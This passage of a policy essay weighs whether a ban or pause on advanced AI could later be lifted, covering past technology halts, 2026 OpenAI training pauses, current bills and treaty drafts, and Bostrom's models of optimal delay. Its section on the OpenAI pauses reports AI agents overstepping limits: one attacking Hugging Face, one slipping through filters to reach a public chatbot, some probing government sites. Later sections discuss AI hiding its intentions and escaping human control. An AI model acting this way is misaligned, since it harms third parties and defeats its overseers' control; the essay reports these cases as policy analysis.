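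A legal scholar has collected many less familiar cases of technological restraint. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, or "death dust", even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Engineers dropped nuclear-powered aircraft because of cost and danger. In England, investors reportedly avoided mechanised sawmills for a long time because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

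Most of these halts had no exit clause because they had no law behind them. Governments could have resumed the work at any time, but usually didn't want to. A halt can therefore last for decades even when governments are free to end it. In the previous section's terms, it may last because q is low or because good news never came, and we can't tell which from its age alone. The sawmills show the opposite problem, since people believed in a ban that didn't exist, and no legislature could have repealed it.

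The scholar doesn't expect AI to follow these examples easily. Restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of development with no profitable product along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies earn money from each new generation of models, and several of them compete. These features make a halt harder to start but should make it easier to end, at least while the companies still exist and can lobby to end it. An AI ban could still become harder to lift for other reasons, for instance if chips pile up and governments fear a sudden jump in capability.

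### Why the cases don't give a probability

Six of the nine halts in the table have ended or are ending, but two-thirds may be a poor estimate of q for an AI moratorium, because people choose such lists from cases they happen to remember. They may remember lasting bans better than short pauses, and they may forget technologies that were dropped so early that nobody had to defend the decision.

A count also doesn't measure q, which concerns only what happens after good news. A count includes bans that last because the news was bad or because the banned activity is wrong. For example, the 1963 test ban has survived, and few people would call that a failure to correct a mistake.

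Suppose governments have imposed 100 halts (the numbers here are invented). In 60 cases the technology turned out to be safe enough, and governments lifted 48 of those halts. In the other 40 it turned out to be dangerous, and they lifted none. Then q, the share of halts lifted when the technology was safe enough, is 48 out of 60, or 0.8, but only 48% of all the halts ended. If a critic remembers all 52 halts that lasted but only a quarter of the 48 that ended, the critic's list will contain 12 lifted halts out of 64, or 19%. The same history could therefore support an optimistic or a very gloomy view of AI, depending on which figure is used.

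The share of bans that have been lifted also depends on when they are counted. The American ban on supersonic flight over land would have looked permanent in 2023, when it was 50 years old. In 2025 the president ordered its repeal, after the company Boom had flown a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground.

The cases are better evidence of why halts end than of how often they do. In the DNA, virus-funding and European crop cases, the halt ended after somebody wrote rules. This makes "until there are rules" a promising condition for a moratorium, though the rules took more than three years for the viruses and about five for the crops, which is a long time by the standards of AI development.

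### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The most recent halts to frontier AI development were voluntary and much shorter. In July 2026, after its AI attacked the start-up Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that in the meantime the company isolated risky work from the internet, attacked its own systems to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors.

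This first halt ended in stages. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many tasks involving its Astra model also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and safety research had priority.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filters and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported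 that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻 (*OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*). Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had tightened its security and disconnected frontier training from the internet (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Anthropic also paused some of its training, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

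These pauses resemble the one before Asilomar. The people who stopped the work wanted to restart it, and they named particular problems that engineers could fix. The pauses are good evidence that a company will lift its own pause when it thinks it has solved the problem, but weaker evidence that it would stay paused if it hadn't, because OpenAI both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. A company loses little of its lead in a two-week pause, so these cases don't show what it would do while a competitor overtook it.

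OpenAI has suggested making such conditions permanent. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, the company said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power were still an aspiration.

### How the AI proposals would end

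A government could not end a national or worldwide ban as casually as OpenAI ended its pauses. Current proposals differ on who could lift a ban and what evidence they would need.

| Proposal | What would end the halt | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | A comprehensive AI law that expressly ends it | Congress and the president | The halt continues |
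| S. 5493, ban on superintelligence | No stated condition | Congress and the president | The ban continues |
| S. 5493, pause on other advanced AI | A working regulator with rules and a review process | Mainly the new department | The pause continues |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Nobody named | The prohibition continues |
| MIRI draft agreement | No binding condition | The executive council, by consensus | The agreement continues |

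In all five rows, the halt stays in place if a government does nothing. Supporters can defend this as caution, since an accidental restart could be catastrophic. But it also means that good news alone would not lift the halt. Somebody would have to persuade the people in the third column to act on it.

The data-centre bill quoted by the Washington Examiner requires a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". One Congress cannot stop another from repealing its laws, so this wording doesn't make the halt permanent. It mainly prevents courts or companies from treating the halt as over once Congress has passed the protections the bill requires. If Congress passed every protection but left out the sentence ending the moratorium, builders would still need a second law, and under the Senate's long-standing rules 41 senators can block most bills. The conditions also cover electricity prices,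 jobs and union labour, so a senator satisfied about safety could hold out for something else. But AI companies would have a strong reason to support a comprehensive law that they might otherwise oppose.

S. 5493's permanent ban on superintelligence would stay in force even if researchers found a reliable way to control it, unless Congress repealed or amended the law. Sanders and Casar would end the pause on other advanced AI when the new regulator is "up and running" and has clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. Conditions like this have worked before, but this one depends heavily on who runs the department. A president who opposed AI could leave the top job empty, while one who favoured it could appoint a loyal secretary and issue weak rules within weeks. Even a well-supported agency takes time to build. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010,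 and it opened a year later but had no director until January 2012 because of opposition in the Senate.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has the condition for lifting a ban that is closest to the reason for imposing one, "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. It also requires "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't set a threshold for either or name who would decide whether it had been met. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpassed people at every task. The statement leaves unclear whether a fall in that share to 20%, or to 2%, would count as consensus.

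Conditions for lifting a ban can remain unmet for decades when they depend on a technical solution. California in 1976 and Wisconsin in 1983 stopped new nuclear power plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of the waste permanently. It still has no permanent site for spent fuel. Wisconsin's legislators ended the halt in 2016 by repealing the law, even though the condition had not been met.

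Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains why it is hard to write good conditions for ending an agreement. A condition should track the real danger, and everyone should be able to tell when it has been met, but these aims usually conflict. Progress in safety research tracks the danger well but is harder to check. A fixed date is easy to check, but it could arrive before AI has become safer, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. Finke also warns that companies would work hard to satisfy a condition on paper, while others might try to keep an agreement in force after it stopped being useful.

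MIRI's draft agreement would last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues suggest when governments might lift it, for instance once alignment researchers, who try to make AI do what people intend, have solved problems reliably for years and agree that their methods work. They also mention controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. The agreement's articles don't include these suggestions. The executive council would hold a review conference every three years and could amend the agreement only by consensus. The agreement's technical body could change some details more quickly, including the limits on training, unless the council vetoed the change.

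With only the United States and China on the council at first, either could keep the main restrictions in place. Suppose that after good news each member has an independent 80% chance of agreeing to lift them. The chance that both agree is 64%, which is above the 49% that a pause needed in the two-period example. With five members, it would fall to 33%. In reality the members would influence one another, so the fall might be smaller, but a larger council would probably be slower to lift the halt.

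Finke would reverse the default by having the agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for allowing more powerful AI. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This makes it much easier to end a halt, whether the halt was mistaken or justified. If two parties each have an 80% chance of supporting an extension after bad news, and both must agree, there is a 36% chance that the limits lapse while AI is still dangerous.

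Great powers have found it fairly easy to leave arms control treaties, sometimes while the danger remained. This suggests that an early exit from an AI ban is a serious possibility. Finke examined eight international agreements, or families of agreements, on weapons and the environment, and found that none set criteria for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. Several ended because a member wanted to leave or conditions changed. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and in 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build missile defences. A note to *Article XV*, an earlier version of MIRI's clause on withdrawal, adds the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had no end date. The United States withdrew from it in 2019.

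MIRI's draft would make leaving much harder. A country would have to give 12 months' notice, cite extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests, and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before leaving. Even after leaving, it could face the attacks that the draft allows as a last resort. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States or China would be even harder to coerce, so the exit rules would be weakest for the countries most able to build superintelligence.

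## Is banning AI harder to undo than building it?

The United States or China could probably leave MIRI's draft agreement. Critics worry more that countries would stay in, and that a worldwide ban on superintelligence would become harder to lift each year until it was permanent in practice. They argue that this makes a ban the least reversible choice governments have. Supporters answer that building superintelligence is even less reversible, because it could cause human extinction, whereas a legislature can repeal a law. The critics are right that a ban could become hard to lift, but it would be the least reversible choice only if superintelligence were almost certain to be safe.

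### How a temporary ban could become permanent

In 2023, one critic put the chance of a long legal delay at 10–50%. The critic expected governments to extend a temporary moratorium by default, because there was no obvious way to prove a new AI system safe. A dangerous system might hide its intentions even from people examining it closely, and the critic doubted that companies required to rule this out could do so within decades, or perhaps even centuries.

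Some supporters of a pause agree that AI can't be proven safe. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and a writer calling for a global pause agreed that any method of controlling AI could only be probabilistic. Another supporter, replying to the 2023 critic, wanted restrictions "forever" on any system that wasn't "pretty rigorously provably safe". Anyone who holds both views is asking for a permanent ban, even if they call it a pause.

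Governments could lift a ban without formal proof of safety or near-total consensus. Carlsmith warns against demanding either, because humanity faces other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, while it waits. Bostrom modelled how imperfect tests could guide the decision. In his model, developers test a system each time they have cut its risk by a fifth, and a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 30% of the time. Such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they usually expose a very dangerous system. The best policy in the model is to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. The harder problem is probably political. An official who lifts a ban after good but inconclusive tests has to publicly accept some chance of killing everyone, and few would want to do so even if the chance were 1%.

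Delay can also make lifting a ban more dangerous by creating what people in this debate call an overhang. During a halt, chips and methods accumulate, but nobody is allowed to use them to train frontier models. When the halt ends, developers can use all of them at once, and capability may jump. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. The table applies that rate to halts of different lengths.

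| Length of halt | How much further the same chips go if research continues at full speed | If research slows to a quarter of that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 times | 1.7 times |
| 5 years | 180 times | 3.7 times |
| 10 years | 33,000 times | 13 times |

The ten-year figures show how a ban could become harder to lift the longer it lasts. They are not forecasts, since trends like this seldom last that long, and new chips would add to all of them. The 2023 critic pointed out that people would see the jump coming and might hesitate to lift the ban, and the overhang would grow while they hesitated. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related objection, that AI progress is smoother when capabilities work goes faster, and that smoothness matters more than extra time.

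The size of the overhang depends mainly on what a ban covers. A law that stopped only large training runs would build up the largest overhang, because researchers could still publish better methods and factories could still make better chips. MIRI's draft also covers research and chip-making, which is partly why it is so intrusive. Governments could also release the accumulated capacity gradually, using something like the adjustable cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied. Carlsmith would prefer limits that continue to apply at each new level of capability, and thinks it misleading to imagine a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. Such limits are a good answer to the overhang, but they require much of the enforcement system to stay in place after the ban officially ends.

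Bostrom suggests that the right day to end a ban might never seem to come. He compares this to a swimmer who plans to get into cold water but balks at the edge. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. People give far more weight to what happens now than to what happens soon, so they change their plans when the moment arrives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lifting a ban carries an immediate risk worth −10 and later benefits worth 15, and that each year of delay reduces the benefits by 1. Officials give the present full weight and everything later half weight. To them, lifting the ban today is worth −10 + 7.5 = −2.5, while lifting it next year is worth half of −10 + 14, which is 2. So they plan to lift it next year. When next year comes, lifting it immediately is worth −3 and postponing it another year is worth 1.5, so they postpone it. After four years, the benefits have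 shrunk so much that even planning to lift it the following year is no longer worthwhile. Officials who gave every year equal weight would have lifted the ban immediately, for a gain of 5.

A ban could drag on in the same way even if every official were consistent. The people who run governments are usually neither very old nor very ill, and they may have good personal reasons to wait a few decades for safer AI. After those decades, a new group of fairly healthy people would be in charge, with the same reasons to wait.

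But a bias towards the present can also end a ban too early. A company that builds a powerful model earns revenue from it now, while any disaster comes later, and a government that needs economic growth before an election has a similar incentive. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless procrastination in most cases. He is more concerned about procrastination by a single dominant power, or by an international body with wide discretion over timing.

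The people who want a ban lifted may also lose influence as it goes on. AI companies would lobby hard in the first few years, but after 20 years many of them would be gone and their engineers would have other careers. In 2011, Germany's power companies wanted their reactors back, but they no longer do. Meanwhile, inspectors would depend on the ban for their jobs, and so might people whose work AI would otherwise have automated. The 2023 critic expected people with their own moral or economic reasons to take over a pause that others had meant to be temporary. Bostrom thinks a halt is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it as a practical measure than if it follows a mass campaign that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful.

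The institutions that enforce a ban may remain after the reason for it is gone. Carlsmith finds monitoring chips at least somewhat scary, but thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms would be far worse. The 2023 critic thought such surveillance would become unavoidable, because training a system as capable as a person might eventually take only 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost about $1 million at the time. A ban lasting more than a few decades would therefore plausibly need a global police state. The effects of that police state might persist after the ban ended, as political attitudes in eastern Germany have outlasted the Berlin Wall.

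One commenter on Bostrom's paper replied that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global tyranny, and that large data centres are no harder to control. This is a fair reply for now, but it will weaken as training gets cheaper. A ten-year ban is therefore a very different proposal from a hundred-year ban, even if both start with the same rules. Carlsmith notes that unrestrained AI development could also concentrate power in a government or company.

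### What waiting costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die each day, and Bostrom argues that this changes how people should think about the risk from AI. He answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" as well, of age and disease. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease rather than to someone playing Russian roulette. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but without it the patient will die fairly soon.

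His break-even risk of 97% comes from a simple model that compares 40 remaining years without superintelligence with 1,400 after a successful launch. The second figure assumes that medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that constant rate the average remaining life is 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, an immediate launch lengthens the average life if

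(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

For instance, an immediate launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone at once still gives an expected 140 years of life, much more than 40.

The 97% figure, the best-known in the paper, depends heavily on superintelligence extending average remaining life to 1,400 years. If it extended remaining life only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. Bostrom also tried a fairly ordinary discount rate of 3% a year, under which 40 years of remaining life are worth about 18 present years and 1,400 years are worth about 33. The highest acceptable risk then falls to about 44%.

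Never launching and launching today are also not the only options. In his more careful models, Bostrom asks how long people should wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. In the simplest version, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, a risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year gives a delay of 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%, and each further year would cost more in ordinary deaths than it saved. When the logarithm is zero or negative, the best delay is none.

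Bostrom repeated the calculation with other ways of valuing life. The table gives his results for a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Every year counts equally | 3% discount rate | Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | The same, with each extra year worth a little less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once | Launch at once |
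| 1% | Launch at once | 29 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

If safety research moves quickly, the best delay is short under every version, because the work is soon done. If it makes little or no progress, the best choice may be to launch at once or never to launch, depending on how people value their own future. People who disagree about a ban may therefore disagree about how productive safety research would be during it.

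Carlsmith found that the model overstates early deaths. An average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die each year if the rate is constant, but the actual figure is about 0.75%, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people alive today are not old. If m₀ is 0.75%, the best delay in the 9.4-year case becomes about 20 years. But a constant 0.75% understates later deaths, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The best delay within the model is probably between the results for the two rates.

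Medical progress would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now. MIRI's draft would keep medical AI legal, so a ban of that kind would still allow some of the research that could reduce deaths during the wait.

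### The people Bostrom leaves out

All these results count only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom says so in his subtitle, and he warns that other factors would have to be considered before anyone could say which timing was best overall. But in 2003 he had concluded that, if everyone who might live in future also counts, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. If civilisation might otherwise last a billion years, one per cent of its future is ten million years, and the people who died during the delay would be a tiny fraction of everyone who would ever live.

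Carlsmith thinks that leaving future people out of a question about extinction is "a morally glaring omission". But counting them doesn't settle the matter as easily as the 2003 calculation suggests. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that the usual case for delay rests on assumptions that are not strictly utilitarian. Someone who cares only about total welfare would need a reason to think that AI systems that replaced humanity would have worse lives, or no conscious lives. The 2023 critic added that a civilisation that waited a million years might no longer share our values, which many people also fear about AI.

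Counting future people also makes a permanent ban look worse. Carlsmith assumes a risk of 0.1% a year from other threats to humanity's survival. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. If superintelligence could remove most of that risk, a civilisation that never built it would probably lose its long future anyway.

Many online commenters on Bostrom's paper objected that people alive today don't only care about their own lifespan, but also want their children to live and humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that he would endorse the paper's moral view only as one part of a more plausible one. He also argued that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in later millennia. This is true, but even governments that neglect the distant future don't accept extinction in exchange for a longer average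 lifespan.

One commenter tested how much the results depend on this. Suppose people have a fairly small concern for future generations and would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them by accepting a longer delay. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the delay roughly doubles, from 9.4 years to about 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%.

Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom defines the risk more generally as the expected share of humanity that dies. By that reasoning, a deal that killed 97% of people today and gave the other 3% lives of 1,400 years would be worth accepting, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would accept it, which shows that average lifespan is a poor guide when the stakes are this high, even though the arithmetic still holds. Other readers pointed out that superintelligence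 could lead to something worse than death, for instance if whoever controlled it enslaved everyone else. A model that treats a failed launch only as a quick death can't include such outcomes.

### The reply that nobody can undo extinction

Supporters of a ban start with the danger of building advanced AI. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's research scientists predict an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Two of MIRI's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and want a worldwide ban with no end date. Others give lower odds of catastrophe that are still enormous by the standards of any other technology. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

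If these people are even roughly right, a mistaken ban would be easier to undo than a mistaken launch. Legislatures, scientists and libraries would still exist after a ban, and someone could argue for repeal, whereas a mistaken launch might leave nobody to correct it. Lord Browne made the point for RUSI by recalling the first nuclear test. Some of the scientists had feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. He argued that today's leading AI scientists are reporting the opposite, that they have no means in sight of controlling a system more intelligent than people.

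Losing control of a superintelligence could be permanent even if it didn't kill everyone. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, describes systems that could overpower a state's security forces and pursue their own aims. A government that had lost control to such a system could pass a law against it but not enforce it. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also doubts that a safety breakthrough would be enough without a ban, because nothing would stop another company from rushing ahead without using the breakthrough.

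Miotti argues that governments will not always be able to ban superintelligence, as a plan to wait until the danger becomes clear assumes. Like Barnett, he expects better algorithms and smaller chips to take away the option of a ban, possibly within a few years. Deciding not to act can therefore become irreversible before anyone builds a dangerous system.

Governments might also never get a clear signal. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines accidents and attacks that might shock governments into acting, including a pandemic caused by AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It concludes that quite plausibly none of them would lead to an adequate response. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (September 2026), Soares called for immediate action on the warning signs already visible. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*,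 urged governments to prohibit superintelligent AI now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

Carlsmith is much less certain of catastrophe, but he thinks many arguments against restraint are incomplete. Some opponents accept that in some realistic cases humanity survives only if it slows AI down a great deal. If they still rule out slowing down, he writes, their position in those cases amounts to "our plan is to die". He estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give future generations. He thinks safety researchers could easily achieve that for several years, though maybe not for decades.

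The critics' best response is to dispute the premise. In 2023 the critic of long pauses argued that the case for catastrophe was abstract, that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, and that even an AI with bad motives might prefer bargaining to killing everyone. Bostrom also thinks it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims conflict with ours, would kill all humans. The last point still has some force. The evidence from GPT-4 looks much weaker now, given the incidents that led to OpenAI's pauses in 2026. Those incidents make it hard to put the chance that superintelligence would be fatal near zero, though they don't show that it would be.

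### Which mistake is harder to undo?

Lifting a ban requires people who are alive and still in charge, so a ban is the least reversible policy only if building superintelligence has no realistic chance of ending in human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

Critics can repair the claim by adding the risk of a permanent global tyranny, but they would then have to compare its probability with that of extinction from superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a ban has a 2% chance of causing an unbreakable tyranny. The ban is then the greater danger only if the tyranny would be more than five times as bad as extinction. Critics who think the two are about equally bad need to show that tyranny is more likely than extinction, which is much harder than showing that it is possible.

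A more defensible claim is that a permanent ban is harder to undo than a pause or strict regulation, and adds little protection if the pause or regulation can be enforced. Even Bostrom's simplest model supports this. His 97% figure compares launching at once with never launching. Suppose instead that governments impose a ban with a fixed chance, λ, of being lifted each year, and that researchers have made superintelligence safe by the time governments lift it. People alive today can then expect another (1 + 1,400λ)/(1/40 + λ) years of life.

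| Average time until governments lift the ban | Risk above which the ban is better than launching at once |
|---|---|
| They never lift it | 97% |
| 1,000 years | 93% |
| 100 years | 69% |
| 20 years | 32% |
| 10 years | 19% |

If a 10% risk remained when governments lifted the ban, the figure for 20 years would be 39% instead of 32%. Most of the gap between 97% and the figures at the bottom of the table would still come from assuming that the ban lasts forever. These figures also leave out future generations, whose interests would usually favour more caution. As in the two-period example, the chance that governments lift the ban after good news matters most.

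Many supporters of a ban would accept this version of the claim. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay in which genetically enhanced researchers work out how to build it safely. Malo Bourgon, also of MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build a superintelligence at some point. The AI Futures Project proposed a delay until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be "a serious mistake", and doubts that humanity could keep to such a decision. The permanent layer of S. 5493 is an exception, because it has no condition for ending.

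Each side relies on premises that it often leaves unstated. Critics who oppose even a temporary ban have to believe that the risk is low, that researchers would reduce it too slowly to justify the wait, or that the ban would become hard to lift however carefully governments wrote it. Supporters have to believe that extinction or loss of control is a realistic outcome, that governments could not safely delay the ban, and that enforcing it would not create a comparable danger. They also have to believe that safety research, or something else during the ban, would make a later launch safer.

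Supporters of a permanent ban would need to show that the risk would stay very high however long researchers worked on it. In Bostrom's basic model, if every year of life counts equally, never launching is best only when the risk is 99% and there is no safety progress. With a 3% discount rate, never launching is also best at a 50% risk, but again only if there is no progress. Even at a 99% risk, research that reduced it by 1% a year would make a launch worthwhile after about 97 years.

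## Can a ban be tight enough to work and still temporary?

A ban tight enough to stop AI development from moving abroad or into hiding would be harder to undo. Governments would have to close every place the work could go, and then no rival's progress would force anyone to ask whether the ban was still needed. Leaving some places open would preserve that pressure, but also much of the danger.

Development outside a ban also produces evidence. If a laboratory in a country without the ban trained a much more powerful model and kept it under control for several years, the countries with the ban would learn something they couldn't learn from their own weaker models. Under a worldwide ban with no gaps, nobody would run that experiment. But governments might also abandon a ban with gaps for bad reasons, because a rival's progress puts pressure on them whether or not its models are safe.

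### Bostrom's three kinds of halt

Bostrom compares three ways of halting AI development. In the mildest, the leading developer spends some of its lead on extra precautions. This needs no regulator, and it can hardly become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is very clear, the competitor might agree to stop too, but others would keep arriving. The main weakness is that the halt would be short. Bostrom thinks any developer's lead is only a few months and it is unclear who is ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

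A government moratorium can last longer because it binds every company in the country. Bostrom thinks it is also more likely to outlast its purpose. He adds that it raises the risk that AI becomes a military project, or that a government uses AI to seize powers it should not have.

An international prohibition could reduce those two risks if it covered all new frontier systems and members could verify compliance. But Bostrom thinks it is the most likely of the three to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. If members enforced it loosely to avoid this, the work would continue in the least cooperative states and in secret programmes run by members that cheated. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement between the United States and China that was not enforced elsewhere would probably hold for only a couple of years before another country caught up.

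Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these outcomes is, so his comparison can't show how tight a halt should be. The two-period example can at least show what that depends on.

### Adding leaks to the two-period example

In that example, AI was catastrophic with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise brought a benefit of 100, or 90 after a pause. A pause was worth 81q, where q was the chance that the government lifted it after good news. This assumed that nobody built dangerous AI in the meantime. Now let f be the chance that displaced work causes the catastrophe anyway when AI is dangerous, and let D again be the size of the loss:

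value of a pause = 81q − 0.1·f·D

Suppose a tight regime, with inspections everywhere, has f = 0.05 and q = 0.5, and a loose one, which leaves several countries outside, has f = 0.3 and q = 0.8.

| Loss if AI is catastrophic (D) | Proceeding | Tight regime | Loose regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 38 | 49.8 |
| 1,000 | −10 | 35.5 | 34.8 |
| 2,000 | −110 | 30.5 | 4.8 |

The tight regime is better than the loose one only when D is above about 970. At D = 500 it is slightly worse than proceeding, because it prevents a fairly small expected loss and has only an even chance of ending after good news. Two people could therefore agree about how well inspections work and how politicians behave, but disagree about enforcement because one of them thinks the worst case is much worse. Someone who counts future generations will usually put D far higher than someone who counts only people alive today.

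If the probability of catastrophe is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the tight regime is better whenever D is above about 430. If it is 0.05, D has to exceed about 2,050.

The formula probably makes the loose regime look better than it is, because it assumes that governments never lift a pause after bad news. If rivals' progress gave the loose regime a 20% chance of ending when AI was dangerous, the point at which the tight regime becomes better would fall from about 970 to about 620. The formula also errs in the other direction, because it leaves out the chance that displaced work succeeds when AI is safe, which would give people the benefits even if the ban stayed in place. If that happened with the same probability f, the point would rise to about 1,090.

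The tight regime needs only a small improvement to match or beat the loose one throughout the table. If q rose from 0.5 to 0.65, the tight regime would be about as good as the loose one at D = 500 and much better at higher losses. A good remedy therefore makes a tight ban easier to lift after good news, without letting more work escape or making the ban much easier to lift after bad news.

Some choices that make a ban tighter also slow the restart. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their existing AI chips in monitored sites. They acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might then be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but so would everyone else once the ban ended. If scrapping the chips cut f from 0.05 to 0.02 but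 the slower restart reduced the benefit from 90 to 60, the tighter ban would be worth less than the looser one unless D exceeded 4,500.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. It reverses the default in the current proposals, under which a halt continues if nobody acts. The clause is easy to add, but the risk is that AI will still be dangerous on the expiry date, and opponents could then end the ban just by blocking the renewal vote.

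Suppose a sunset clause raises q in the tight regime from 0.5 to 0.8 but also creates some chance that the halt lapses after bad news.

| Loss if AI is catastrophic (D) | Tight regime, no sunset clause | With a 10% chance of lapsing after bad news | With a 30% chance of lapsing after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 38 | 57.6 | 48.1 |
| 1,000 | 35.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 |
| 2,000 | 30.5 | 35.8 | −2.2 |

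If the chance of lapsing is 10%, the clause helps in every row, but if it is 30%, the clause helps only in the first. The time between renewals therefore matters a great deal. If each vote has a 5% chance of failing while AI is still dangerous, a halt that must be renewed every year has a 64% chance of lapsing within 20 years, compared with 19% for one that must be renewed every five years.

Routine renewal could make a sunset clause useless. Congress has renewed its yearly clause on edited embryos since 2015, and an AI ban could be renewed just as routinely. A fixed end date also gives companies and governments a reason to stockpile chips and hire researchers in the final year, so they can race as soon as the halt ends.

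Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses only in passing, as a way to keep the institutions that enforce a halt from becoming entrenched. That suggests a safer use for them. The powers to interview researchers and inspect private sites could expire every few years unless renewed, while the limit on training stayed in force. If legislators failed to renew one of those powers, enforcement would be weaker, but large training runs would still be illegal.

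### Permission from an independent authority

The alternative that Marcus preferred to S. 5493 is based on wording by Anthony Aguirre, who had proposed an indefinite limit on training in 2024. It would still allow narrow AI tools, as well as systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Before building anything more powerful, a company would have to show an independent body, with "high assurance", that the system would be aligned and that people could control and oversee it.

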